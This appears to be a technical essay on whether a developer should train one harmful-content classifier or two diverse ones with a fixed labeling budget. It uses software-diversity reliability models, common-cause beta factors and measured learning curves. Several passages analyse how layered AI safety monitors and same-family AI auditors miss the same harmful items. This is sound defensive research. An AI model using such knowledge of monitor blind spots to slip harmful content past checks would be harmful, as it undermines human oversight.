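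The pair therefore lets through 52 harmful items per 1,000. That is more than twice as many as it would if the two classifiers' misses were independent, but about half of what the single classifier lets through. The miss correlation is 0.27, well below the break-even of 0.66. The result would reverse only if harmful items differed much more in difficulty. For example, if one item in ten were so hard that every classifier trained on 10,000 labels missed it, and each classifier missed 4.4% of the rest, each would still miss 14% overall. The pair would then let through 102 items per 1,000, compared with the single classifier's 100.

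Littlewood and colleagues give an example of their own, with four possible programs and five possible inputs, in which diversity helps much less. On average, a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037. If failures were independent, the pair's probability would be 0.00003. The second program therefore catches only 36% of the first one's failures. That is still enough to justify splitting a budget on the square-root curve, but not on the steeper curve in Sha's formula.

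The same model covers flawed guidelines. If both teams follow a rule that wrongly treats some kind of request as harmless, θ(x) is close to 1 for those requests, no matter how carefully the developer keeps the teams apart.

### Methods that find different items hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both teams work in the same way. Littlewood and Miller dropped that assumption in 1989. In their model, the manager can make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes, and each method has its own difficulty function. Littlewood and colleagues give the result for a pair with one version from method A and one from method B:

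joint failure rate = E[θA·θB] = E[θA]·E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be zero or negative. If the inputs that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than it would if the two classifiers' errors were independent.

For a classifier, a method might be a way of getting labels. One team could have people label real conversations while the other has a language model write and label examples from a list of rules. Suppose the two methods produce classifiers with these miss rates:

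| Harmful items | Share of all harmful items | Method A misses | Method B misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Requests in less common languages | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Requests disguised as fiction | 10% | 10% | 90% |

A classifier from either method misses 14% of items overall. Two classifiers from method A would both miss the same 84 items per 1,000, with a miss correlation of 0.53. One from each method would both miss 20, with a correlation of almost zero. If each classifier in that mixed pair missed all the items that are hard for its method and none that are hard for the other, two items per 1,000 would get past both, and the correlation would be −0.15.

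Mixing methods is safe on average, because the joint failure rate of a mixed pair is never higher than the average of the rates for two A's and two B's. This follows from the fact that (θA − θB)² can't be negative. But a developer who knows that A is much better than B may do better with two A's. Littlewood and colleagues point out that B's versions might be weak enough to fail often even on the inputs where A's versions tend to fail. Two methods that are individually inferior can also make the best pair.

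Real cases of negative correlation exist. In the Knight and Leveson data, Popov and colleagues found 54 pairs out of 162 in which both versions had faults but never failed on the same input. In another 72 pairs, at least one version never failed. All joint failures came from the remaining 36. Littlewood and Miller also found negative correlation between two methods in one set of experimental data, though Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. They see no way for an engineer to justify assuming negative correlation in a real project before measuring it.

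The analogy with programs is limited because a developer can easily merge two sets of labels, but can't merge two finished programs into one with the strengths of both. A single classifier trained on 10,000 labels from each method would have many examples of both hard kinds, and might miss few of either. So the gap between 84 and 20 is a good reason to buy both kinds of labels, but a weaker reason to train two classifiers. Separate training helps most where the two sets contradict each other, because a classifier trained on the merged set would learn a compromise between the right label and the wrong one.

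Keeping teams apart also has a drawback. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family, but Boeing decided against it for the 777. Littlewood and colleagues recount that it would have meant restricting communication between software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defense against errors in the requirements. Labelers who can't discuss hard cases with the other team, or freely question the people who wrote the policy, lose a similar defense.

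### Insurance against a bad batch of labels

The comparisons so far use averages, but the developer will build only one system. Popov and colleagues treat the result of developing each version as uncertain, and they value a second version partly as protection against an unusually bad result.

The argument needs only two assumptions. The first is that a pair can't fail more often than the better of its two versions, however much their failures overlap. The second is that the projects are separate, so one turning out badly doesn't make the other more likely to. The chance that the pair exceeds a given failure rate is then at most the product of the two versions' chances of exceeding it. For a 90% chance of meeting a target, each version in a pair needs only about a 68% chance of meeting it alone, compared with 90% for a single version.

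Labeling projects can also go wrong. A team may misread the policy, hire careless annotators, or sample from the wrong kind of conversation. Suppose this happens one time in ten, and that a classifier trained on the resulting labels misses 50% of harmful items, however many labels it has. The single classifier then misses 10% nine times out of ten and 50% otherwise, for an average of 14.0%. In the worst case for the pair, the better classifier catches everything the other one does. The pair then misses 14.1% unless both projects go wrong, which happens one time in a hundred, so its average is 14.5%. That is half a point worse than the single classifier, but the chance of missing half the harmful items falls from 10% to 1%. If the two classifiers' misses were independent, the pair's average would be 3.1%.

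This protection has limits when the budget is fixed. Popov and colleagues compare a pair with one of its members, but the developer compares it with a single classifier trained on twice as many labels as either member. If the requirement were a miss rate of at most 12%, the single classifier would meet it nine times out of ten. Neither half-budget classifier would meet it alone, so the guarantee would not help, and the pair could meet it only if the two classifiers missed different items. The developer might also detect a classifier that misses half of all harmful items by testing it, provided that someone other than the team at fault labeled the test items. Pooling two teams' labels in one training set would also give some protection, but the classifier would still learn from the bad half.

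How much a second version helps also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Knight and Leveson data, pairs were 64 times less likely than single versions to fail on a given input, but only ten times less likely to fail at least once in 10,000 inputs, and 3.5 times less likely to ever fail. The 3.5-fold advantage remains because some programs have no faults that matter, whereas classifiers always have some. Suppose one attacker sends 100 different harmful requests, and each is an independent trial. A classifier that misses 10% of them on average will almost certainly let at least one through, and a pair with a joint miss rate of 2% will do so 87% of the time.

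The risk argument also supports making the two teams use different methods when the developer doesn't know which method is better. Suppose labeling goes wrong 3% of the time with method A and 30% of the time with method B. If each team picks its own method and chooses A 70% of the time, there is a 1.2% chance that both projects go wrong. If the developer assigns A to one team and B to the other, the chance falls to 0.9%. According to Popov and colleagues, letting teams choose is safer only if they pick the better method at least 76% of the time.

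Popov and colleagues also compared pairs of programs written for an open programming problem. They found faults in 21% of the C programs and 10% of the Pascal programs. Of the pairs with one program in each language, 1.6% failed on some input, compared with 2.3% of pairs drawn regardless of language. The mixed pairs did better because they always included a Pascal program, and Pascal programs were less often faulty. Where both programs were faulty, their faults never coincided in 24% of mixed pairs, compared with 40% of pairs drawn regardless of language. But only three Pascal programs were faulty, too few to say much about how the languages differ.

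## The case for measuring dependence first, and what measuring costs

Sha's rule and Hatton's both let a manager choose before anyone writes code. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) doubted that such a rule could be trusted. They examined Hatton's assumption that the advantage of several versions over one grows as the versions become more reliable. They found one data set that fits this assumption and another that contradicts it, and concluded that developers need to measure how strongly the versions' failures depend on each other.

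### Two experiments, two trends

They began with Knight and Leveson's 27 programs. To imitate a better development process, they removed programs one at a time, starting with the worst. At each step they compared the failure rate of the average program with that of the average trio using a two-out-of-three vote. With all 27 programs, voting was 19 times better. After four removals it was only 7 times better, and after 15 it was 92 times better. Removing the best programs instead mostly shrank the advantage. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini took these results as broadly agreeing with Hatton.

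But the 92-fold figure depends on very few events. The published rates imply only four cases in a million inputs where two of the 12 remaining programs failed together. Removing one more program cut the advantage to 54-fold, and removing another left no joint failures.

The other data came from Eckhardt and colleagues, who reported in 1991 on the 20 programs from the NASA-led experiment. They ran each program on about 900,000 inputs under six conditions, some of which simulated failed sensors.

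| One program fails, per million inputs | Three voting programs fail, per million | Advantage of voting |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 18 | 2.1 |
| 73 | 17 | 4.3 |
| 83 | 17 | 4.9 |
| 472 | 140 | 3.4 |
| 6,387 | 100 | 64 |
| 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 |

Here the advantage tends to shrink as the programs become more reliable. The amount of dependence also varies with the conditions, even when the programs stay the same. The voting programs failed about as often as independence would predict in the condition with the 64-fold advantage, but about 4,000 times as often as independence would predict in the condition with the 2.1-fold advantage. A developer who measures the overlap between two classifiers on one kind of harmful request therefore can't assume it will be the same on another.

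Littlewood, Popov and Strigini accept that neither experiment was designed to answer their question. Discarding programs after seeing them fail is a poor imitation of a better development process, and a broken sensor doesn't make a program worse. But they cite a simulation by Djambazov and Popov in which dependence increased with reliability, as in the second data set.

Their data also support Hatton more than their conclusion does, because the data undermine his claim about the trend more than his preference for several versions. Three versions get a third of the effort each, so to match one version that gets all of it, voting has to be better than one of the three by a factor of 1.7 on the square-root curve, or 3 under Sha's formula. All six conditions meet the first threshold and five meet the second. Still, nobody could have predicted the second experiment's results from the first. Popov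 and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, say that the two camps can't settle their argument rationally until they agree on how to estimate the benefit of diversity in a given case.

### Better versions can be more alike

One reason the benefit is hard to predict is that the work of improving two versions can also change how much they have in common. Popov and Littlewood analyze this in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*. They extend Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which each input x has its own probability of making a randomly chosen program fail. Let ζ(x) be that probability after testing, averaged over all the test suites that the developers might have used. If each version gets its own independently chosen suite, both fail on x with probability ζ(x)². If both get the same suite T, the probability is

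ζ(x)² + Var(ξ(x,T))

where ξ(x,T) is the chance that a program tested on T still fails on x. A suite that happens to overlook a fault overlooks it in both versions, and the variance term measures the result.

Shared labels can have the same effect. Suppose a set of 10,000 labels has an even chance of including examples of a rare kind of harmful request. A classifier misses such requests 10% of the time if its labels include examples and 80% of the time if they don't, or 45% on average. Two classifiers both miss such a request 20% of the time if each is trained on its own set of labels, and 32% of the time if they are trained on the same set.

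Merging the two label sets can still be the better use of the budget. Popov and Littlewood point out that if tests are expensive to create but cheap to run, the developer should merge the two suites and run every test on both versions. This makes the versions more alike but the pair more reliable. The same reasoning suits labels, which cost far more to produce than to reuse. In the example, a merged set of 20,000 labels would have a 75% chance of including the rare kind of request. Two classifiers trained on it would both miss such a request 17% of the time, compared with 20% for separate sets.

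But that figure assumes that the two classifiers miss independently once the labels are fixed. Popov and Littlewood's programs already have different faults when testing begins, whereas two classifiers trained on the same labels may differ little in other ways. If they always agreed, both would miss the request 27% of the time. Separate sets become better once the correlation between these classifiers' misses, with the labels fixed, exceeds about 0.33. The merged set also exposes both classifiers to any wrong labels. Popov and Littlewood compare a mistaken instruction sent to every team to a shared test that adds faults instead of removing them.

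Bishop (2015), in *Modeling the Impact of Testing on Diverse Programs*, is more optimistic about shared tests. In his model, two teams draw their faults from a common pool of likely mistakes, and testing then removes some. The share of faults common to both versions stays about the same if the teams remove faults in the same order, but falls along with the number of faults if each team removes them at random. Removing 90% of faults at random would cut a common share of 10% to 1%. These results depend on common mistakes being no harder to find than rare ones. If testing finds the rare ones first, the remaining faults are those that nearly every team makes.

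Other kinds of contact between teams involve the same trade-off. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, object to treating complete isolation and no diversity as the only choices, as Boeing seemed to do in its reasoning about the 777. Correcting an error in the specification makes each version less likely to fail, but it may lead both teams to see the problem the same way. Suppose two labeling teams share their answers to hard cases, and this cuts each classifier's miss rate from 14.1% to 12% but raises the miss correlation from 0.3 to 0.4. The pair would let through 57 of every 1,000 harmful items instead of 56, so the two effects would nearly cancel.

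### When one cause defeats both

Hardware engineers describe dependence more simply. They usually measure common-cause failures, such as two pumps stopping because they share a power supply, with the beta factor, which Fleming introduced. It is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that also disable the other components in its group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives typical values of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher ones for components that share their surroundings, design or maintenance. The beta factor is still in everyday use, and is one of three models of common-cause failure in *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook for its analysts.

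Let γ be the probability that a common cause defeats every component, and let u be the probability that a given component fails when there is no common cause. Then k components all fail with probability

γ + (1 − γ)·u^k

Adding components shrinks the second term but not the first, so the total cannot fall below γ. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), discussing the safety systems at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, explains that even a rare common cause can account for most of the risk. If two barriers each fail independently one time in a thousand, they fail together one time in a million. A common cause that disables both one time in 100,000 raises that to about 11 in a million.

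Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, applies the same formula to layers of AI safety classifiers. If γ is higher than the joint miss rate that the developer wants to guarantee, the developer can't provide the guarantee by improving the individual classifiers and has to reduce γ itself, for example by using different training data or policies. This result concerns what a developer can prove. The real joint miss rate could be lower, because a cause that weakens every classifier needn't make all of them miss every time.

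Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use the beta factor for AI systems that check other AI systems, and show how it relates to the miss correlation. For two classifiers with the same miss rate p, their formula simplifies to

φ = β(1 − p) / (1 − βp)

When misses are rare, φ and β are nearly equal. For the developer's two classifiers, which each miss 14.1%, the formula gives the following.

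| Beta factor | Miss correlation φ | Harmful items past both, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 31 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 76 |
| 69% | 0.66 | 100 |
| 90% | 0.89 | 128 |

With beta factors typical of good hardware, the pair would easily beat the single classifier's 100, but those figures describe machinery. For an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits, Ghanem and Al-Bander use 90%, which is also an assumption and would make the pair clearly worse. They also acknowledge that two checkers with no shared components may still miss the same hard cases, which a list of shared parts would not reveal.

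The beta factor (β) helps explain why the advantage of a pair varies so much between experiments. Bishop shows that if versions fail independently apart from their common faults, the advantage is close to 1/p for unreliable versions and levels off at 1/β for reliable ones. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (van der Meulen and Revilla, 2008) found this pattern in tens of thousands of programming-contest entries. The advantage rose with reliability and then leveled off at around 100, which implies a β of about 1%. The formula doesn't explain the NASA data, where the advantage fell as reliability rose, unless β changed between conditions.

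Misses shared by two classifiers favor using a single classifier only when more labels would have removed them. If the written policy wrongly permits some kind of request, a classifier with 20,000 labels will miss it just as two classifiers with 10,000 each will. Suppose the single classifier misses 10%, half because of such an error, and more labels would reduce only the other half. Two half-budget classifiers would then each miss 12.1%. If they shared only the misses caused by the policy, 5.5% would get past both, compared with 10% for the single classifier.

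Common causes of failure also change which components to buy. *Optimization of system reliability in the presence of common cause failures* (2007) adds them to the redundancy allocation problem and allows a designer to mix different types of component. The best designs differ from those that ignore common causes. If two identical components each fail 10% of the time, with a beta factor of 10%, they fail together about 1.8% of the time. Replacing one with a component that fails 15% of the time but shares no causes of failure with the other lowers that to 1.5%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* likewise recommends that researchers often give priority to safety techniques with unusual failure modes, even over techniques that fail less often.

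### What a measurement costs

Measuring dependence takes a lot of data when failures are rare. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) estimates common-cause failure rates for US nuclear plants from 15 years of pooled data. For one type of emergency feedwater pump, only five reactors have more than one, so only those five could have a common-cause failure. They had none in 15 years, and at most one independent failure. The estimates were the same as, or close to, what the analysts had assumed before looking at the data.

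Classifiers miss far more often than pumps fail, but test labels still come out of the same budget as training labels. If the true joint miss rate is r, the probability that n harmful test items produce no joint misses is (1 − r)^n, and setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/n. So if 300 harmful items produce no joint misses, the joint miss rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/n, which is why Littlewood and colleagues say it takes 4,600 tests without a failure to establish a failure rate of one in a thousand. A rate of one in ten thousand takes 46,000. Engineers ran a test of that kind on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England.

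The developer only needs to show that the pair misses less than 10% of harmful items, and a test of 30 harmful items with no joint misses would be enough. But the chance of at least one joint miss in 30 items is 45% even if the two classifiers are independent, and 89% if their correlation is 0.43. So the developer usually needs a test large enough to allow for some joint misses.

Suppose the true correlation is 0.43, so that 7.2% of harmful items get past both classifiers. With 400 harmful test items, the developer should see about 29 joint misses, and the 95% confidence interval for the joint miss rate would run from about 4.7% to 9.8%, which only just excludes 10%.

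The developer can get a clearer answer from the same 400 items by looking only at one classifier's misses. There should be about 57, and the other classifier should miss 29 of them, or 51%. The 95% interval is roughly 38% to 64%, well below the break-even share of 71% on the square-root curve. This comparison is clearer because it doesn't depend on whether the test happened to include unusually many hard items.

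| True miss correlation | Share of one classifier's misses that the other also misses | Harmful test items needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 50 |
| 0.2 | 31% | 100 |
| 0.43 | 51% | 400 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 800 |
| 0.6 | 66% | 5,200 |

*Approximate number of items for a 90% chance of showing that the share is below 71%, at the 5% significance level.*

At $1 a label, 400 test items would take 2% of the budget. If the developer then chose the single classifier, it would have 19,600 training labels instead of 20,000, and its miss rate would be 10.1% instead of 10%. A test of 5,200 items would raise that rate to 11.6%. At a correlation of 0.6, the pair misses 9.3%, so wrongly choosing the single classifier would raise the miss rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Close to break-even, a test large enough to identify the better option raises the miss rate more than choosing the worse option does.

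These prices assume that the developer can find harmful items easily. If one item in 100 is harmful, finding 400 of them by labeling random traffic would take 40,000 labels, twice the budget. The developer could label only items that at least one classifier flags, but that sample can't contain joint misses. Having people write harmful requests avoids both problems, though their requests may not resemble those of real attackers. Wrong labels in the test set would also distort the result.

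The test also doesn't measure how good the single classifier would have been. The 71% comes from the assumed learning curve, and with an exponent of 1 it would be 50%. In that case, a measured share of 51% would put the pair almost exactly at break-even. So the developer also needs some idea of the learning curve to use the measurement.

### Spending the budget in stages

The developer can measure dependence before paying for two full label sets. One plan is to have each of two teams label 4,000 items, use another 400 labels for harmful test items, and hold back the remaining 11,600 labels.

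On the square-root curve, each pilot classifier misses 22.4% of harmful items, or about 89 of the 400. At a correlation of 0.43, the other classifier would miss about 50 of those 89, or 56%, with a 95% interval from about 45% to 66%. That interval favors the pair because it is below the break-even share, which is still 71% because it depends only on the exponent. The developer would then give each team another 5,800 labels, and the finished classifiers would together let through 7.3% of harmful items, compared with 7.2% if the developer had split the budget from the start. If the pilot had shown too much overlap, the developer could have merged the two label sets and spent the rest of the budget on one classifier, for a miss rate of 10.1%. Either way, the pilot raises the miss rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, provided the two teams' labels are consistent enough to merge.

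The cost of setting up the second team is a bigger problem, because the developer has to pay it before learning whether the team is worth having. If setup takes $4,000 of the budget and the pilot then favors one classifier, the developer has 15,600 labels left to train it. That classifier would miss 11.3%, compared with 10% if the developer had never hired the second team.

A pilot can also test the choice directly. The developer trains a third classifier on all 8,000 pilot labels and compares it with the pair, with both set to block the same share of harmless items. This comparison needs no new labels and no assumed learning curve. On the figures above, before any adjustment for false alarms, the third classifier would miss about 63 of the 400 test items and the pair about 50. A gap of 13 items could still be partly luck, so the comparison is useful but not decisive.

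The correlation measured in any pilot may change as the label sets grow, a difficulty that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini raised about programs. Suppose 80% of harmful items are easy and 20% are hard, and the pilot classifiers each miss 12% of the easy ones and 64% of the hard ones. If the two classifiers miss independently within each group, the correlation between their misses is 0.25. More labels then bring each classifier's overall miss rate down to 14%. The correlation rises to 0.44 if the new labels mostly help with easy items, so that each classifier misses 2.5% of those and 60% of the hard ones. It falls to 0.12 if the labels mostly help with hard items, so that the miss rates become 8% for easy items and 38% for hard ones.

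The pair wins in both cases, but a pilot result closer to break-even could lead the developer to choose the wrong option. The developer can look for a trend by retraining each classifier on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 of its existing labels and testing every pair on the same 400 items. This takes only computing time.

The developer should also be careful about sending both teams the pilot items on which their classifiers disagreed. Doing so in the second stage would improve each classifier, but in the worst case that Popov and Littlewood describe, the joint miss rate would stay the same while the miss correlation rose toward 1. Once development has begun, the joint miss rate is therefore safer to track than the correlation.

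### When measuring can't change the choice

A measurement is worth paying for only if some plausible result would change the developer's decision. If setting up a second team would cost more than $16,000 of the $20,000 budget, the single classifier is the better choice even when misses are independent, so measuring the correlation is unnecessary. If the learning curve has an exponent of 1/4, the break-even correlation is 0.82, so a developer who is confident that the true correlation is below 0.7 can also skip the pilot and split the budget.

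Suppose instead that the developer considers correlations of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 equally likely. The pair would miss 5.6%, 8.1% or 11.7%, for an average of 8.5%, so without measuring, the developer should choose the pair. A developer who knew the correlation in advance could switch to the single classifier when it was 0.8, lowering the average to 7.9%. Knowing the correlation is therefore worth at most 0.6 percentage points. That is more than a 400-item test costs, if hiring the second team costs nothing. If the three possibilities were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, knowing the correlation would be worth nothing, because the pair would be the better choice in every case.

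Testing is harder to justify on a small budget. With only 1,000 labels, a 400-item test would use 40% of them and raise every miss rate by 29%. At a correlation of 0.43, the pair lets through 28% less harm than the single classifier, so the test would cancel nearly all the benefit of choosing correctly.

Sometimes the developer can rule out the pair before the second team exists. Littlewood and colleagues suggest dividing the inputs into classes and estimating each version's failure rate in each class. Multiplying the two rates within each class and averaging over the classes gives the lowest joint failure rate that a developer should claim, since the versions will probably also share some failures within a class. A developer with one classifier can do this by assuming that a second one would have similar miss rates for each kind of harm. If the result is higher than the miss rate expected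 from one fully funded classifier, the pair is not worth funding. If it's lower, the pair might still miss more than the single classifier, because the developer can't measure some of the overlap within each kind of harm until both classifiers exist.

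## How much more labels improve one classifier, and at what price

A flat learning curve favors splitting the budget. The break-even correlation of 0.66 assumes a fairly steep curve, where a classifier's misses are inversely proportional to the square root of its number of labels, so doubling the labels removes 29% of the misses. Recent measurements on harmful-content classifiers vary in slope, but most of the curves look flatter than this once the training set reaches a few thousand labels.

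### German TikTok comments

The most detailed comparison comes from Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* They trained classifiers to recognize hostility toward immigrants in comments on the TikTok accounts of six German political parties. A language model first picked out 25,974 comments about immigration from about 278,000. Six crowdworkers labeled 5,000 of these, and GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, labeled all 25,974. The crowdworkers and GPT-5.2 were each asked whether a comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy and whether it portrays immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes.

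Hakimi and colleagues kept 1,200 comments with several human judgments each for tuning and testing, and trained on the others. They ran every comparison on four encoders, which are small pretrained language models that a developer can turn into classifiers, with ten random seeds each. On ModernGBERT, a German encoder, macro-F1 (a score on which 1 is perfect) rose from 0.677 with 530 randomly chosen human labels to 0.726 with 3,800. The larger label sets gave these scores on the four encoders:

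| Encoder | 3,800 human labels | 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGBERT | 0.726 | 0.760 | 0.771 |
| gbert-base | 0.735 | 0.736 | 0.759 |
| xlm-r-base | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.752 |
| german-bert | 0.740 | 0.736 | 0.718 |

On ModernGBERT, 21,000 extra GPT-5.2 labels added 0.011. Replacing the human labels with GPT-5.2's on the same 3,800 comments had added 0.034.

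On german-bert, the extra labels lowered the score. This may be due to chance variation in training, because the same encoder improved from 0.708 to 0.739 when the labels came from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. Scores also varied about three times as much across runs and encoders with the full GPT-5.2 set as with the full Qwen3.5 set, so a few bad runs could have pulled the average down.

The labeler's own accuracy helps explain why the curve flattens. GPT-5.2 agreed with the crowd's majority on 84.4% of the 1,200 comments, so a classifier that copied it perfectly would disagree with the crowd on the other 15.6%. ModernGBERT's error rate with 24,774 labels was already down to about 18%, calculated from its published scores. More labels from GPT-5.2 could therefore lower the error rate by only two or three more percentage points, unless GPT-5.2's mistakes are random enough to average out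 in training.

Asking a better question improved the classifier more than adding labels did. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a single overall verdict instead of two answers, its agreement with the crowd fell to 77.3%, and ModernGBERT scored 0.710 on 3,800 labels instead of 0.760. That 0.050 difference is more than four times the gain from the 21,000 extra labels.

### From F1 to misses

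None of these scores is a miss rate. For the harmful class, F1 is

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + misses + false alarms)

and macro-F1 averages this with the same score for the harmless class. Misses and false alarms count equally, so very different classifiers can get the same score. The test set held roughly 221 hostile comments and 799 others. A classifier with 69 misses and 143 false alarms would score about 0.726 on it, but so would one with 100 misses and 85 false alarms. The first misses 31% of hostile comments and the second 45%.

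The published counts of misses follow a less clear pattern than the F1 scores. With 3,800 human labels, the four encoders missed between 65 and 74 hostile comments on average, or 29% to 34%. With 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels, they missed between 55 and 79, or 25% to 36%. For ModernGBERT, the F1 scores and the ratio of false alarms to misses imply that the miss rate fell from about 31% to about 25%, while false alarms fell from about 18% of harmless comments to 16%. But both the labeler and the number of labels changed between the two conditions, and most of the F1 gain came from the labeler.

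Those false-alarm rates are far above the 1% in the developer's example. The test comments were nearly all about immigration, and a classifier is much more likely to raise false alarms on such comments than on ordinary traffic. Holding the rate to 1% would require a much stricter threshold, and the learning curve at that threshold could have a different slope.

As a rough guide, suppose that misses shrink at the same rate as the gap between ModernGBERT's macro-F1 and a perfect score. The learning-curve exponent would then be about 0.08 for the human labels and 0.03 for the GPT-5.2 labels, compared with 0.5 in the developer's example. With an exponent of 0.08, a classifier trained on half the budget would miss 10.6% of harmful items instead of 14.1%, and the break-even correlation would be 0.94. Even if the two classifiers missed exactly the same items, the pair would let through 106 harmful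 items per 1,000, compared with the single classifier's 100.

With a curve this flat, the developer risks very little by splitting the labels between two classifiers. The possible gain is less certain, because if one classifier can't learn to recognize certain comments from 25,000 labels, a second may well miss them too.

### Steeper and flatter curves

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, found a steeper curve at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their system assigns one of four risk levels to posts that set men and women against each other. It chooses the level by a vote among the most similar posts in a library of labeled ones. As the library grew from 1,000 posts to 40,000, the share of posts it rated correctly, averaged over the four levels, rose from 60.7% to 83.6%.

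If the error follows a power law, those two figures imply an exponent of about 0.24, so halving the library would raise the error by 18%. The break-even correlation would be about 0.83, close to the 0.82 for an exponent of 1/4. These results are only loosely comparable to a safety classifier's, because mistaking low risk for medium risk counts as an error and the component that summarizes posts for comparison had its own training set of 100,000 annotated posts.

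Other learning curves level off early. *PSRT* (2025) describes a way to speed up safety classifiers that reason before they answer, and reports no significant improvement between 2,500 and 40,000 training examples. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains a classifier on how a harm score changes while a model reasons. The classifier's performance rose steeply up to a few thousand examples and hardly at all after that. For *MUTEX* (2026), a system that marks toxic passages in Urdu text, increasing the labeled samples from 11,474 to 14,342 raised F1 by only 0.7 points.

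All three started from models that had already learned a good deal. *PSRT* adds a training step to GuardReasoner models, which could already judge harm, so its flat curve mostly measures how much data the added step needs. *GuardReasoner* (2025) reports that expanding the training data improved detection of harmful prompts. But it compared different combinations of datasets, so the larger training sets also contained new kinds of examples.

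The evidence closest to the developer's question comes from Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers on subsets of their data and measured the share of attacks each caught at fixed limits on false alarms. Classifiers trained on more data caught substantially more attacks. Language models wrote and transformed the training examples, which may help keep new examples from repeating old ones.

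Results for harmless examples also suggest that variety can matter more than quantity. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a classifier whose harmless training examples were all safe requests containing a word associated with harm. Because it had no ordinary text to learn from, it gave near-maximum harm scores to 7–11% of ordinary chatbot prompts. Avoiding false alarms on those prompts required a threshold of 0.9995, at which the classifier caught only 40% of harmful requests. Adding ordinary harmless text fixed this, and once it was included, increasing the number of safe requests with harm-related words from 450 to 1,500 brought no further benefit.

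How much the next 10,000 labels would improve the classifier therefore depends on what they contain. If they come from the same traffic and labelers as the first 10,000, the flat curves are probably the better guide.

### What a label costs

Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for human labels on 5,000 comments, or about 8.3 cents per comment. GPT-5.2 labeled all 25,974 for $28, or about 0.1 cents each. The crowdworkers made 8,150 judgments at about five cents each. Training comments got one judgment each and test comments got 3.6 on average, so human labels cost about five cents per training comment and 18 cents per test comment.

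These labels were cheap because the comments were short, typically 13 words. In the main round, each judgment took about ten seconds. The crowdworkers earned £9 an hour and the recruiting platform charged a third on top, so the total was about $16 an hour. At that rate, the $1 per label in the developer's example pays for a little under four minutes of reading, which is more realistic for a long conversation with a chatbot.

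Labeling specialist harms costs more because few people can judge them. If a chemist charged $120 an hour and needed five minutes per conversation, each label would cost $10, and the developer's $20,000 would buy 2,000 labels instead of 20,000. On the square-root curve, a classifier trained on 2,000 labels would miss 32% of harmful items.

Experts may need to label far fewer examples, however. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) describes a Google method for finding unsafe advertisements. A language model labels a large pool of examples, a clustering step finds regions where those labeled safe and unsafe overlap, and experts label only examples from those regions. Between 250 and 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowd labels. At five cents each, 100,000 crowd labels would cost $5,000, while 450 labels from the chemist at $10 each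 would cost $4,500.

Hakimi and colleagues, however, tried four methods of choosing the most informative comments to label, and none reliably did better than choosing at random. Almost all the comments in their pool were already about immigration, so there were few uninformative ones to avoid.

Model labels can also cost more than a tenth of a cent each. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) had models judge 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, many with images. One pass with GPT-5.6 cost between $17 and $63, or 0.4 to 1.6 cents per post, depending on how much of Bluesky's policy the prompt included. The detailed rules are worth the extra cost, because including them roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human reviewers' decisions.

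Harmful examples cost more to collect because they are rare. Only 2.7% of randomly chosen Bluesky posts were harmful, so a developer paying people 8.3 cents per post would spend about $3 for each harmful example. GPT-5.6 with the full policy found 58% of the harmful posts, at about $1 each. But only 31% of the posts it flagged were harmful, so the developer would also get about two wrong "harmful" labels for each correct one. These figures are approximate because the random sample held only about 27 harmful posts.

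### Set-up and quality checks

The price per label leaves out much of the work. Hakimi and colleagues first asked ten annotators a single yes-or-no question and got so little agreement that they redesigned the task. They then recruited eight people, dropped one for failing attention checks and another for disagreeing too much with the rest, and ran a pilot before the main round. The qualification and pilot rounds accounted for 31% of the annotators' pay, though they also supplied test labels. The $416 excludes the failed first attempt and the time spent writing guidelines. GPT-5.2, the second source of labels, was prompted with the same guidelines, so it needed almost no additional design work.

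Clear instructions don't guarantee consistent labels. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), students labeled opinions in restaurant reviews after getting written guidelines and a video. Two of them still misread the task throughout, marking topics as "neutral" when the review never mentioned them. Three students labeled each text, which is enough to outvote one mistaken student but not two.

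Extra votes can even make labels worse. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which only 10% of the images belonged to the class annotators were looking for. The average annotator missed more than half of these, so the majority missed more as the number of votes per image grew. For example, if each annotator independently misses 60%, a majority of three misses 65%, and a majority of five misses 68% at five times the price of a single vote. Correcting the annotators' judgments for this bias before combining them reversed the effect.

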